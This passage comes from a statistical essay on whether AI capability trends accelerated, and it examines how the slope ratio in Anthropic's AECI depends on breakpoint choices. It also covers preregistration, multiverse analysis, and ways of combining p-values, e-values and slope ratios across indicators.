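Anthropic repeated the last step with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The remaining breakpoint gave a ratio between these two.

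The higher figure rests on a late segment with only two models in it, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out 61 days apart. To see what this does to the ratio, suppose that a model lands *J* points above the old line, that the old slope is *b*, and that the later line starts from the old one *T* years earlier. Then

slope ratio = 1 + *J*/(*b* × *T*)

so the same jump gives a larger ratio when the late segment is shorter. Anthropic published the other two quantities in its card for Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview. It put the old slope at 13.6 points a year, from eight frontier models, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the old line. Over 61 days, that gives a ratio of 3.6. Had the jump been spread over a year it would have given 1.4, and over two years 1.2.

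The next table shows the same reasoning applied to both breakpoints, then repeated with one thing changed at a time. Opus 4.6 is assumed to have been exactly on the old line.

| | Break at Opus 4.5 | Break at Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview as reported | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Same score, but released 30 days later | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Score 3 points lower | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.7 in place of Mythos Preview | 1.1 | 1.4 |

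The first row is close to Anthropic's lower figure and somewhat below the upper one, presumably because the April card used slightly different scores or dates. So a one-off jump alone, with no lasting change in slope, would have produced most of the range Anthropic reported.

The release date matters almost as much as the score, although it has little to do with ability. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models, which would make its score less comparable with theirs.

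### How Anthropic checked the result

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in the same document that reported the bend, so outsiders can't tell which choices it made before seeing the scores. Reporting three breakpoints instead of one was a safeguard. The company also had no obvious motive to exaggerate, because a doubling of the pace of progress could have triggered its own safety policy. Flexible choices can hide an acceleration as easily as they can make one appear. The reported range lies on both sides of 2, so a less scrupulous developer could have published only the 1.86 and said that the pace had not doubled.

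In one of two further checks, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and recalculated the ratio (an ablation). It says this confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but writes in its conclusion that the degree of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method. It published no figures for either check, so readers can't judge which description is more accurate.

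The second check was a walk-forward analysis. For each earlier release, Anthropic refitted the whole index using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This is a good test because it exposes a method that finds a break at every release. But there were only eight earlier frontier models, so if a trend line needs at least three, the check gives five earlier departures to compare with Mythos Preview's. If nothing had changed and all six departures were equally likely to be the largest, Mythos Preview's would be the largest one time in six. A stronger conclusion has to rest on how far it exceeds the others, and Anthropic gave no figures for this check either.

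Anthropic says the greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. It used the ones it normally tracks internally, and acknowledged that this is a selection. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could help estimate its score precisely.

The published error bars only partly reflect this. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the middle 95% of the results. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so the refits differ less than fits to independent sets would. The average of a random fraction *f* of a list has a variance around the full average of (1 − *f*)/*f* times the usual squared standard error. For *f* = 0.8 that is a quarter, which halves the width of the interval. If the AECI behaves roughly like an average, and Anthropic did not rescale the results, its intervals should be about twice as wide.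 Even the wider intervals would not account for how the original list of benchmarks was chosen.

### Why the range is not a confidence interval

The range between 1.86 and 4.3 only shows how the answer changes when Anthropic moves the breakpoint and leaves the data alone. It is not a margin of error, so its middle, about 3, isn't necessarily the best estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and this range has no such guarantee.

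All three ratios depend on the same score for Mythos Preview. If luck or a favourable set of benchmarks had raised that score by 3 points, all three would be too high. In the earlier table, removing those 3 points moves the range from 1.9–3.6 to 1.4–2.2. So the true ratio could easily lie below the whole published range, and trying more breakpoints would not have revealed this.

The width of a range also depends on who chooses the analyses. A fourth, earlier breakpoint would probably have lowered the bottom of the range, and leaving out Opus 4.6 would have removed the top, though neither change adds any information about Claude models. The ratios also estimate slightly different things, because the one with a break at Opus 4.5 reflects how fast the frontier had moved since November, and the one with a break at Opus 4.6 how fast it had moved since February. If progress was speeding up month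 by month, both ratios could be right.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Preregistration keeps the analysis choices from depending on the data, because the analyst publishes a dated plan before the data exist and then follows it. For the AECI, a plan would have to specify the benchmarks, the rule for the frontier, the break date, the shortest acceptable late segment and the cut-off for declaring an acceleration. It would also have to specify whether the model allows a one-off jump, since the April result depended heavily on that choice.

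A test like this need not take long. Suppose Anthropic had set the break at April 2026, allowed for a jump at that point, and then released a frontier model every two months, each with an independent error of 2 points. After six months, the standard error of the new slope would be about 5.4 points a year. If the slope doubled from the old 13.6 points a year, the increase would be 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly clear evidence. A 50% increase would be only 1.3 standard errors after six months, but 3.0 after a full year.

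The list of benchmarks is the hard part to preregister. As models improve, a fixed list stops measuring the frontier within a year or two, so analysts have to specify in advance how they will replace benchmarks. Preregistration also doesn't make the plan a good one. An analyst who commits early to analyzing minutes instead of their logarithms will get the promised false-alarm rate, but for the wrong question. And it is too late to preregister a test for the bend in 2024, because analysts have already seen those data.

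Without a rule, people have to rely on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about each new model and then decides by feel whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions turn out well, but disputes the one on AI research in November 2026.

### Running every reasonable analysis

Researchers who already have the data can instead run all the defensible analyses and show every result. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues did this in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), using a study of whether women's religious and political views shift with their fertility cycle. They prepared the data in more than a hundred ways, for example with different definitions of being single. For some effects, the p-values ranged from below 0.05 to nearly 1, so the published result had depended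 on choices readers could not see.

For an AI index, the multiverse might combine two start dates, three breakpoints, two rules for the frontier and two sets of benchmarks, for 24 analyses in all. Epoch AI did a smaller version of this by preparing its data in four ways. The most useful result is often which choices make the analyses disagree. If the ratio changes a lot with the breakpoint and hardly at all with the benchmarks, the analyst knows to examine the choice of breakpoint.

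An informal example followed METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) worried that METR's chart of AECI scores framed the data too strongly, and redrew it without trend lines, with only public models, and with only Opus models. dprkay favoured a reading in which scores jumped at Mythos and then followed a slope 1.63 times the old one. But dprkay had expected a jump and a moderate acceleration from the start, and later drew more lines that left out the smaller Sonnet models. Each choice is reasonable, but someone with other expectations might have stopped at a different chart.

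A multiverse analysis can't show how surprising its results are, because all of its analyses use the same data and their errors can be correlated. If the errors were independent, 12 of 20 analyses would find a significant acceleration by chance about once in 50 billion times. The chance rises to about 3.7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) added a test that takes this into account. They sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them above a chart of the choices behind each one. Then they shuffle the data to remove any real effect, run all the analyses again, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets that give as large a median estimate, or as many significant results, as the real one. They tried the test on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people.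 Only a small share of the 1,728 analyses were significant, and shuffled data often gave as many significant results.

The artificial histories described earlier for break-date searches keep the trend but remove any acceleration, whereas shuffling the release dates of AI models would remove both. The analyst runs all 24 analyses on each history and records the median slope ratio. If fewer than 5% of the histories have a median at least as large as the real one, the acceleration is significant at the 5% level for the whole set of analyses.

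The joint test depends on the error model, just as a search for a break date does. It also covers only the choices on the list. Someone who leaves the scale or the type of benchmark off the list has still made that choice, and may have made it after looking at the data. The test can reject the claim that nothing accelerated in any of the analyses, but it doesn't show which slope ratio to believe. Most of the scores behind the AECI are private, so only Anthropic, or an outside body given access by Anthropic, could run the test on it properly.

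### What the next models showed

Scores from new models can help distinguish a one-off jump from a faster trend, and this test does not depend on anyone's earlier choices. The two explanations predict nearly the same score in April but very different scores by the autumn. Later models would stay the same distance above the old trend line after a jump, whereas that distance would keep growing if the slope had doubled.

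Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about 1.0 point above the old line, within the error bars. It was weaker than Mythos Preview and set no record, so Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio. Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier either, according to Anthropic (2026). These results are consistent with the jump but suggest that it was limited to the Mythos models. Mowshowitz attributed the jump to Mythos's larger size.

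Later models scored higher. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds a model, which also changes older models' scores, so the table gives both the original scores and those from the September refit.

| Model | Card | AECI when first reported | 95% interval | September refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 160.7 |
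| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 162.0 |

The gain from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is 0.7 points in the original figures and 2.5 points in the September refit. Which version of the data to use is therefore one more choice, and it is easy to make without noticing.

The June refit put Mythos Preview's best version at 158.9. Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was, but the two were about equally far above it. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic interpreted the jump as a one-time upward shift of the whole trend line.

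The figures roughly support this. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points above Mythos Preview in the June refit, and Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5 in the September refit. The combined gain was 4.9 points in 147 days, or about 12 points a year, which is slightly below the old slope. The two late slopes described above, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year, would have produced gains of 11.6 and 27 points over the same period.

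If each score has an independent error of 2 points, about what the published intervals imply, the standard error of the 12-points-a-year slope is about 7. The evidence is then decisive against a slope of 67.4 and fairly strong against 28.8, but it can't distinguish the old slope from one about 50% steeper. If Anthropic's intervals are half as wide as they should be, even a doubling of the old slope remains possible.

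Anthropic also changed how it reported this test after the first result was in. The three later cards gave the distance from the old trend line, which is arguably the better measure, instead of an updated slope ratio. Anthropic's decision to leave Opus 5 out of the frontier is harder to defend. Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest so far, but Anthropic excluded it because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Anthropic had counted Mythos 5 as a new frontier point even though its lead over Mythos Preview was also well within the error bars. The April rule, which dropped only models that failed to advance the frontier, would have included Opus 5, and by September the company was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier. The exclusion probably made little difference. It may even have kept the ratio slightly too high, since Opus 5 scored only 0.8 points above Mythos 5, less than the old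 trend gains in a month.

Opus 5 also complicates Mowshowitz's explanation. It was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, which would not be expected if the jump were due only to the size of the Mythos models. Anthropic did not interpret Opus 5's score as a further change of slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive.

Evidence from the autumn reopened the question. METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 (the general-access version of Mythos 5.1) at tasks with checkable answers. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, which drew on unreleased models, gave a range of AECI estimates consistent with a real acceleration.

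### Whether a large effect makes the choices harmless

One could reply that these worries matter only for marginal results. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, about five months of progress at the old rate, and the ratio was above 1 at every breakpoint. On this view, no reasonable choice would make this result disappear.

The reply is largely right about the claim that Mythos Preview departed from the trend, provided that earlier models stayed close to the trend line. Suppose the eight earlier frontier models were evenly spaced and scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 1 point. A new model 5.8 points above the line would then have a one-sided p-value of about 0.002, after allowing for uncertainty in the line itself. That result would survive a Bonferroni correction for 25 independent analyses, and so a correction for many more if they were correlated. With a standard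 deviation of 2 points, the p-value would be about 0.03, which would not survive correction for even two independent analyses. Anthropic describes the earlier trend as steady, which favours the smaller standard deviation.

A large ratio is much weaker evidence than a large departure, because short segments produce large ratios by chance. With an error of 2 points in the last score and a late segment of 61 days, the slope ratio has a standard error of about 0.9. Even if nothing had changed, the ratio would exceed 2.4 about one time in twenty. With the same error and a late segment of a year, it would exceed 1.24 equally often. An analyst who picks the breakpoint with the largest ratio will therefore tend to pick the one supported by the least data.

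A large departure from the trend could also come from a systematic error like the one Lewis suspects in the ECI. If most of Anthropic's internal benchmarks mainly tested the skills in which Mythos Preview had improved most, every analysis would overstate the departure, even with any one family of benchmarks removed.

The size of the jump also could not show whether faster progress would continue. In April, a one-off gain and the first two months of a much faster trend would have given Mythos Preview the same score, and no choice of breakpoint or benchmarks could have distinguished them.

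## Combining p-values into one test

With the corrections described so far, we judge each indicator separately. A combined test merges all the p-values into one, which measures the evidence against the global null hypothesis that no indicator has accelerated. Weak evidence from many indicators can then add up, even if none of them is significant alone.

A small combined p-value shows that at least one indicator has accelerated, but not how many or which. *Directional integration and pathway enrichment analysis for multi-omics data* gives the alternative hypothesis for Fisher's method, the best-known combined test, as a non-zero effect in at least one dataset. Suppose nine of ten indicators are exactly on their old trends, with p-values of 0.5, and the tenth has a p-value of 0.00007. Fisher's method still rejects, at the 5% level, the null hypothesis that no indicator has accelerated.

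### Fisher's and Stouffer's methods

Fisher's method, from 1932, uses the statistic

−2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₘ)

For an indicator that has not accelerated, −2 ln *p* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and a mean of 2. The sum over *m* independent indicators of this kind follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. In the example set, the ten logarithms add up to −25.63, so the statistic is 51.3, compared with about 20 expected by chance. With 20 degrees of freedom, the combined p-value is about 0.00015.

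Stouffer's method, from 1949, first converts each p-value to the matching *z*-score. It then computes

*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)/√*m*

The *z*-scores in the example set range from −1.17 to 2.75 and add up to 11.18. Dividing that sum by √10 gives 3.54, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0002.

Both results are far stronger than the smallest single p-value, 0.003. But both methods assume that the errors in the ten indicators are independent.

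### Repairs when the correlation is known

Stouffer's method is easy to correct for correlation between indicators. If every pair of the ten *z*-scores has a correlation of *r* = 0.6, their sum has a variance of 64 instead of 10, so the analyst should divide the sum, 11.18, by 8 instead of 3.16. *Z* falls from 3.54 to 1.40, and the p-value rises from 0.0002 to 0.08. This is the same as treating the ten indicators as an effective number of 1.6 independent ones. Even a small correlation matters. The p-value is 0.005 at *r* = 0.1 and 0.033 at *r* = 0.3, and it rises above 0.05 at about *r* = 0.4.

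An analyst who ignored a correlation of 0.6 between indicators would get many false alarms. With ten unchanged indicators and a 5% significance level, the analyst would wrongly find an acceleration 26% of the time using Stouffer's method and about 19% of the time using Fisher's.

Brown published a repair for Fisher's method in 1975, which *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out. Correlation leaves the average of Fisher's statistic at 2*m*, but raises its variance from 4*m* to

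4*m* + 2 × (sum of the covariances between all pairs of terms)

Brown approximated the new distribution with a stretched chi-squared distribution that has the same average and variance. The stretching factor is the variance divided by twice the average, and the degrees of freedom are twice the squared average divided by the variance. At *r* = 0.6 each covariance is about 2.2, so the variance rises from 40 to 240. The stretching factor is then 6.0, and the degrees of freedom fall from 20 to 3.3. Dividing the statistic of 51.3 by the stretching factor gives 8.55, which has a p-value of about 0.047.

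A later version, the empirical Brown method, estimates the covariances from the data. *Uncovering Oncogenic Mechanisms of Tumor Suppressor Genes in Breast Cancer Multi-Omics Data* used it because the combined studies shared samples of normal tissue, and this overlap inflated Fisher's statistic. AI benchmarks similarly share models.

These corrections depend on an accurate estimate of the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 measured on 19 models, the size of Krakauer's sample, has a standard error of about 0.15. Varying the correlation by two standard errors in either direction moves Stouffer's p-value between 0.03 and 0.12, so error in the estimate could determine whether the result is significant.

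### Rules that hold under any dependence

Some rules need no estimate of the correlation. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction used as a combined test, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of indicators. This gives 0.03 for the example set. Hemerik notes that this test rejects the global null exactly when the ordinary Bonferroni correction would flag at least one indicator.

An average of p-values is not itself a valid p-value. Suppose that two indicators have not accelerated and that, in 5% of possible histories, both p-values fall below 0.05 and add up to exactly 0.05. Each p-value can still be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But the average is 0.025 in all of those histories, so it is at or below 0.025 at least 5% of the time, whereas a valid p-value would be that low at most 2.5% of the time. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*,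 cite an older proof that doubling the average always gives a valid p-value and that no smaller factor does in general.

They also worked out the factors for other averages. For ten indicators, the factor is *e* (about 2.72) for the geometric mean and about 4.56 for the harmonic mean. The example set gives the following results.

| Rule | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| 10 × smallest | 0.03 |
| 4.56 × harmonic mean | 0.086 |
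| 2 × fifth smallest | 0.096 |
| *e* × geometric mean | 0.21 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.48 |

The third rule comes from Rüger, who showed that *m*/*k* times the *k*-th smallest p-value is a valid p-value if the analyst fixes *k* in advance. The smallest of these values over all *k* is Simes's p-value, which is 0.03 here and equals the lowest level at which Benjamini-Hochberg would flag anything. Simes assumed that the tests were independent. Hommel's version, which allows any dependence, multiplies Simes's p-value by 2.93, the factor also used in Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction, and gives 0.088.

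Twice the arithmetic mean does badly because large p-values dominate it. The average of ten p-values has to be 0.025 or lower for the combined test to reject at the 5% level, so a single p-value above 0.25 prevents rejection. According to *Testing with p*-values* (2020), the rule often has less power than Bonferroni unless the p-values are very highly correlated. In Vovk and Wang's simulations, Bonferroni did best when the tests were nearly independent, the arithmetic mean did well when the tests used almost the same data, and the geometric mean did well in most cases.

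### The Cauchy combination and the harmonic mean

Two newer rules try to avoid both the need for a correlation and the cost of guarding against the worst case. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed averaging a transformed version of each p-value:

*T* = average of tan((0.5 − *p*) × π), with a combined p-value of 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

In the example set, *T* is 16.5 and the combined p-value is 0.019. The smallest p-value contributes 64% of *T*, and the five smallest together contribute 99%.

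If an indicator has not accelerated, its transformed p-value follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The average of several Cauchy variables has the same distribution as each one if they are independent or all equal, so the same cut-off is exactly right in both cases. Liu and Xie proved that it also becomes accurate for correlations between these extremes as the significance level shrinks, if every pair of test statistics follows a two-dimensional bell curve.

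The harmonic mean p-value is *m* divided by the sum of 1/*p*. For the example set, that is 10/533, or 0.019. Wilson (2019) showed in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* that it can be read directly as an approximate p-value when it is small. A more exact test at the 5% level compares it with 0.040 for ten indicators, and here gives a p-value of about 0.021. Wilson tried the method on genetic data from 170,911 people and found stretches of chromosome 12 associated with neuroticism, although no single variant there was significant.

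The approximation is good at very small significance levels but less accurate at 5%. Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests*, simulated two-sided tests and found that none of these rules always kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5% when the correlation was 0.5. The excess can be slight. With five heavy-tailed test statistics and the same correlation, the harmonic mean gave false alarms 5.2% of the time and the Cauchy combination 4.5%, compared with 11.6% for Fisher's method and 2.7% for Bonferroni.

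*On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests* (Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this pattern. It covers a very broad class of dependence in which several p-values can be extremely small together. As the significance level shrinks, the harmonic mean's false-alarm rate approaches the intended level throughout this class, while the Cauchy combination's rate is often too low.

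Both rules also need accurate small p-values. Yang and Xue (2026) show in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* that even complete independence does not make a combined test valid if the individual p-values come from the wrong distribution. This is a real danger with AI indicators, because many have only about ten frontier models. Suppose an analyst calculated the 0.003 in the example set from a bell curve, but had estimated the noise from ten models. The correct p-value would be about 0.014. This would raise the Cauchy result from 0.019 to 0.039 and the Bonferroni result from 0.03 to 0.12. Stouffer's p-value at *r* = 0.6 would only rise from 0.08 to 0.09.

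Another weakness of the Cauchy combination is that a p-value near 1 can cancel one near 0. If the last indicator in the example set had clearly slowed down, with a p-value of 0.997 instead of 0.88, the Cauchy result would rise from 0.019 to 0.052. A benchmark on which models are nearing full marks could easily produce such a high p-value. The harmonic mean would hardly change. For the Cauchy combination, Gui and colleagues suggest limiting how negative the transformed values can become.

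The Cauchy combination and the harmonic mean also improve on Bonferroni less than they may appear to. Gui and colleagues proved that, when errors are normally distributed and not perfectly correlated, both methods almost always give the same result as Bonferroni as the significance level approaches zero. At the 5% level they keep some advantage, mostly when many indicators have accelerated, and the advantage is largest when extreme results tend to coincide. In the extreme case of ten identical p-values, Bonferroni multiplies the shared value by ten, while the other two methods leave it unchanged.

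Geneticists value the speed of these rules. Liu and Xie screened 15,279 genes in about 10 seconds, compared with nearly 12 days for three older tests that needed resampling. With ten AI indicators, speed hardly matters, and an analyst with the underlying scores can resample to find the right cut-off for any rule. The Cauchy combination and the harmonic mean are more useful to an outsider who has only published p-values.

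### E-values

An e-value is another measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe it as the outcome of a bet. Someone stakes 1 unit against the null at odds that would bring no profit on average if it were true, and the e-value is the amount they end up with. If the null is true, the bet can return 20 units or more at most one time in twenty, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. An e-value of 20 or more is therefore significant at the 5% level, and the reciprocal of an e-value serves as a p-value.

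E-values are easy to combine, however strongly they are correlated, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. If ten e-values each have an expected value of at most 1 under the global null, their mean does too. The analyst can compare that mean with 20 without estimating any correlations.

This guarantee greatly reduces the test's power. One valid way to convert a p-value is *e* = 1/(2√*p*), whose average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1. It turns 0.003 into 9.1 and 0.88 into 0.5. The mean *e* for the example set is 2.7, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.38. Vovk and Wang give a family of such conversions, but none would bring the mean above 4.4.

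Part of the loss comes from converting p-values to e-values, so it is better to calculate e-values directly from the estimates. For example, the analyst can take the probability of the observed *z*-score if the true acceleration is two standard errors, and divide it by the probability if there is no acceleration. If the errors follow a bell curve, this ratio is e^(2*z* − 2), where e is about 2.72. The smallest p-value in the example set then gives an e-value of 33, and the mean of all ten e-values is 6.5. This is better, but still only as strong as a p-value of 0.15.

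Averaging loses the rest, but no rule does better without some information about how the e-values depend on each other. Vovk and Wang proved that no other rule that treats all the e-values alike can beat the simple average when the combined e-value exceeds 1, which is the case that matters. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) reports that Wang has since extended the result to rules with unequal weights, and *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions* (2025) gives a shorter proof.

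If the indicators are independent, the analyst can multiply the e-values instead. The ten converted values multiply to 359, which gives a p-value of 0.003. But multiplying can overstate the evidence when the errors are positively correlated. If two *z*-scores have a correlation of 0.6, the product of the e-values calculated directly from them averages 11 under the null instead of 1. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) shows that an excess of this kind grows exponentially with time when evidence keeps arriving.

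Astronomers have recently averaged e-values in a problem that resembles the one AI indices pose. The DESI galaxy survey publishes its measurements in stages, and each release reprocesses the earlier data. Kim, Mota and Tamosiunas (2026), in *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal*, tested whether dark energy changes over time. The first release gave an e-value of 1.05 and the second gave 33.97, which by itself exceeds the significance threshold of 20. Outsiders didn't know how closely the releases were related, so they could not multiply the two values. The average is 17.51, which is below the threshold.

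Anthropic's AECI has the same structure, since the company refits the whole index whenever it adds a model. Anthropic could average one e-value from each system card and run a new test at every release without working out how much the versions overlap. It would have to fix the weights in advance, which Kim and colleagues admit they had not done before the second DESI release. It would also have to fix the size of the acceleration it was looking for. The second DESI release gave Kim and colleagues an e-value of 144 with a narrow range of alternatives and 10.7 with a wide one.

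### One strong signal or many weak ones

The next table applies the main rules to the example set and to two more invented sets. In one, a single indicator has a p-value of 0.001 and the other nine have 0.5. In the other, all ten have 0.1.

| Rule | Example set | One at 0.001, nine at 0.5 | Ten at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assuming independence** | | | |
| Fisher | 0.00015 | 0.16 | 0.0008 |
| Stouffer | 0.0002 | 0.16 | 0.00003 |
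| **Using a known correlation of 0.6** | | | |
| Smallest p-value | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.36 |
| Brown | 0.047 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| Stouffer, adjusted | 0.081 | 0.35 | 0.055 |
| **Approximate, no correlation needed** | | | |
| Cauchy | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| **Valid under any dependence** | | | |
| 10 × smallest | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
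| Average of converted e-values | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Rules based on the smallest p-value detect the single strong signal and miss the ten weak ones. Stouffer's method does the opposite, and Fisher's lies between them because its logarithm gives extra weight to small p-values. The Cauchy combination and the harmonic mean behave much like Bonferroni when one signal stands out, but unlike Bonferroni they don't multiply the p-value by ten when all ten are equal. In Liu and Xie's simulations, the Cauchy combination kept good power whether few or many signals were real. *MATCH* (2026) compared several rules on 20 p-values and found that the Cauchy combination had the highest power, followed by the smallest p-value and then the harmonic mean.

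For a broad acceleration, Stouffer's method with an adjustment for correlation is the best choice. If the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, it is the most powerful test for detecting a rise of the same number of standard errors in every indicator. If all ten indicators have accelerated by two standard errors, a test on one indicator detects this 64% of the time, and the adjusted test on all ten detects it 80% of the time when the correlation between errors is *r* = 0.6. The gain is modest because the errors are so strongly correlated.

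The same test usually misses a narrow acceleration. If one indicator has accelerated by four standard errors and the other nine have not changed, adjusted Stouffer detects it only 13% of the time, while Bonferroni does so at least 92% of the time. A rule based on the smallest p-values is therefore better for early warning that *any* capability has accelerated, while Stouffer's is better for judging AI progress in general.

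The example set contains a few fairly strong signals and several weak ones, so at *r* = 0.6 the test based on the smallest p-value gives 0.020, while Stouffer's method gives 0.081. This is decent evidence that at least one indicator accelerated, but weaker evidence of a general acceleration. The analyst has to choose the combining rule before seeing the p-values, because these ten can yield a combined p-value anywhere from 0.00015 to 0.48.

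## Averaging measured speed-ups, or building one index first

A combined p-value measures the evidence that something has accelerated, but not how large the acceleration was. To estimate its size, an analyst can measure each indicator's slope ratio and average the results, or merge the indicators into one index and measure its slope ratio. Economists can also keep the series separate and look for one break date that they all share.

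### Averaging slope ratios

Meta-analysis, the usual way to average estimates from several medical studies, can also average speed-ups across indicators. Averaging the logarithms of the slope ratios works best, because a doubling of pace on one indicator and a halving on another then cancel out. The analyst also needs the standard error of each log ratio, which is easy to calculate from a published interval. For example, Epoch AI estimated a slope ratio of 1.85 for the ECI, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The logarithms of those limits are 0.87 apart, and a 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.26.

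Some indicators don't have a log ratio. For example, the rental price of AI chips fell for years and then rose, so its slope ratio is negative and has no logarithm. An analyst would have to leave it out or use a combined test. The analyst also has to fix the break date in advance, because searching for it will push up every ratio before averaging.

A fixed-effect analysis assumes that all the indicators have the same true ratio and that the estimates differ only by chance. If the errors are independent, it weights each estimate by 1/*s*², where *s* is the standard error. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true ratios vary around an average. Its weights are 1/(*s*² + τ²), where τ² (tau squared) is the variance of the true ratios' logarithms, and adding τ² makes the weights more equal. An indicator with a standard error of 0.1 counts 16 times as much as one with a standard error of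 0.4 under fixed effects, but only 2.7 times as much under random effects with a τ² of 0.077.

Random effects suit AI progress better, because revenue and mathematics scores are unlikely to speed up by exactly the same factor. The result then describes a wider population of indicators, of which the measured ones are a sample.

Suppose four indicators have slope ratios of 1.9, 1.4, 2.0 and 1.0, each with a log standard error of 0.25. (The numbers are invented, but the standard error is close to the ECI's.) The logarithms of the ratios are 0.64, 0.34, 0.69 and 0, and their average is 0.418, which gives a pooled ratio of 1.52.

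| Assumption | Standard error of the average | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same true ratio, independent errors | 0.125 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Same true ratio, errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.209 | 1.01–2.29 |
| True ratios differ, errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.251 | 0.93–2.48 |

So the same four estimates can look like clear evidence of a general acceleration or like weak evidence, depending on the assumptions. The last row comes from

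variance of the average = (observed variance of the log ratios)/*m* + *r* × *s*²

where *m* is the number of indicators and *r* the correlation between their errors. The observed variance, 0.102 here, already includes each indicator's own luck and any real differences between indicators. It can't include shared luck, which moves all the estimates by the same amount, so the analyst has to add that separately. The shared part does not shrink as *m* grows. A hundred indicators with the same average and the same spread would still give an interval from 1.03 to 2.23.

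### Why shared errors make the spread more telling

Shared errors make the average less certain but the *differences* between indicators more certain. If an unusually strong release had lifted all four estimates, it would have lifted the flat one too. Chance can separate the indicators only through the error specific to each one, which has a variance of (1 − *r*)*s*².

In the example, the log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.32. If the true ratios were all the same and the errors were independent, the expected standard deviation would be 0.25. The standard test divides the sum of squared deviations by *s*², which gives 4.9 and a p-value of 0.18, so the spread could easily be due to chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the expected standard deviation falls to 0.16, the test statistic rises to 12.3, and the p-value falls to about 0.006. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence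 would therefore be too confident about the average and not confident enough that the indicators really differ.

Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance leaves a τ² of 0.077, or a τ of 0.28, so the true ratios typically differ from their average by a factor of about 1.3. But four indicators are far too few to measure this spread well, and the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.09 to about 1.2.

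A prediction interval gives the range in which the true ratio of one more indicator should lie. It is calculated by adding τ² to the variance of the average, and in the example it runs from 0.73 to 3.2. A common adjustment for small samples widens it to between 0.3 and 7.6. So even if the average indicator has sped up by half, that is very little evidence about a field that none of the four indicators covers.

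### When nobody knows the correlation

The examples use a correlation of 0.6, and the answer depends on that value. With random effects, the interval widens from 1.01–2.29 at a correlation of 0.3 to 0.87–2.66 at 0.9.

In *Robust variance estimation in meta-regression with dependent effect size estimates*, Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010) found a way to estimate the variance of the average without choosing a value for the correlation between errors. The analyst sorts the estimates into clusters, such as all the results from one laboratory. Errors can have any correlation within a cluster but must be independent between clusters. With equal weights, the method adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster, squares each total, sums the squares and divides by *m*², where *m* is the number of estimates. If the errors in a cluster tend to go the same way, its deviations add up instead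 of cancelling, and the estimated variance is larger.

This method works well with many clusters, and simulations by Hedges and colleagues suggested that 20 to 40 could be enough. Tipton's later corrections improved it for smaller samples, but they can't make an analysis with only a handful of clusters reliable.

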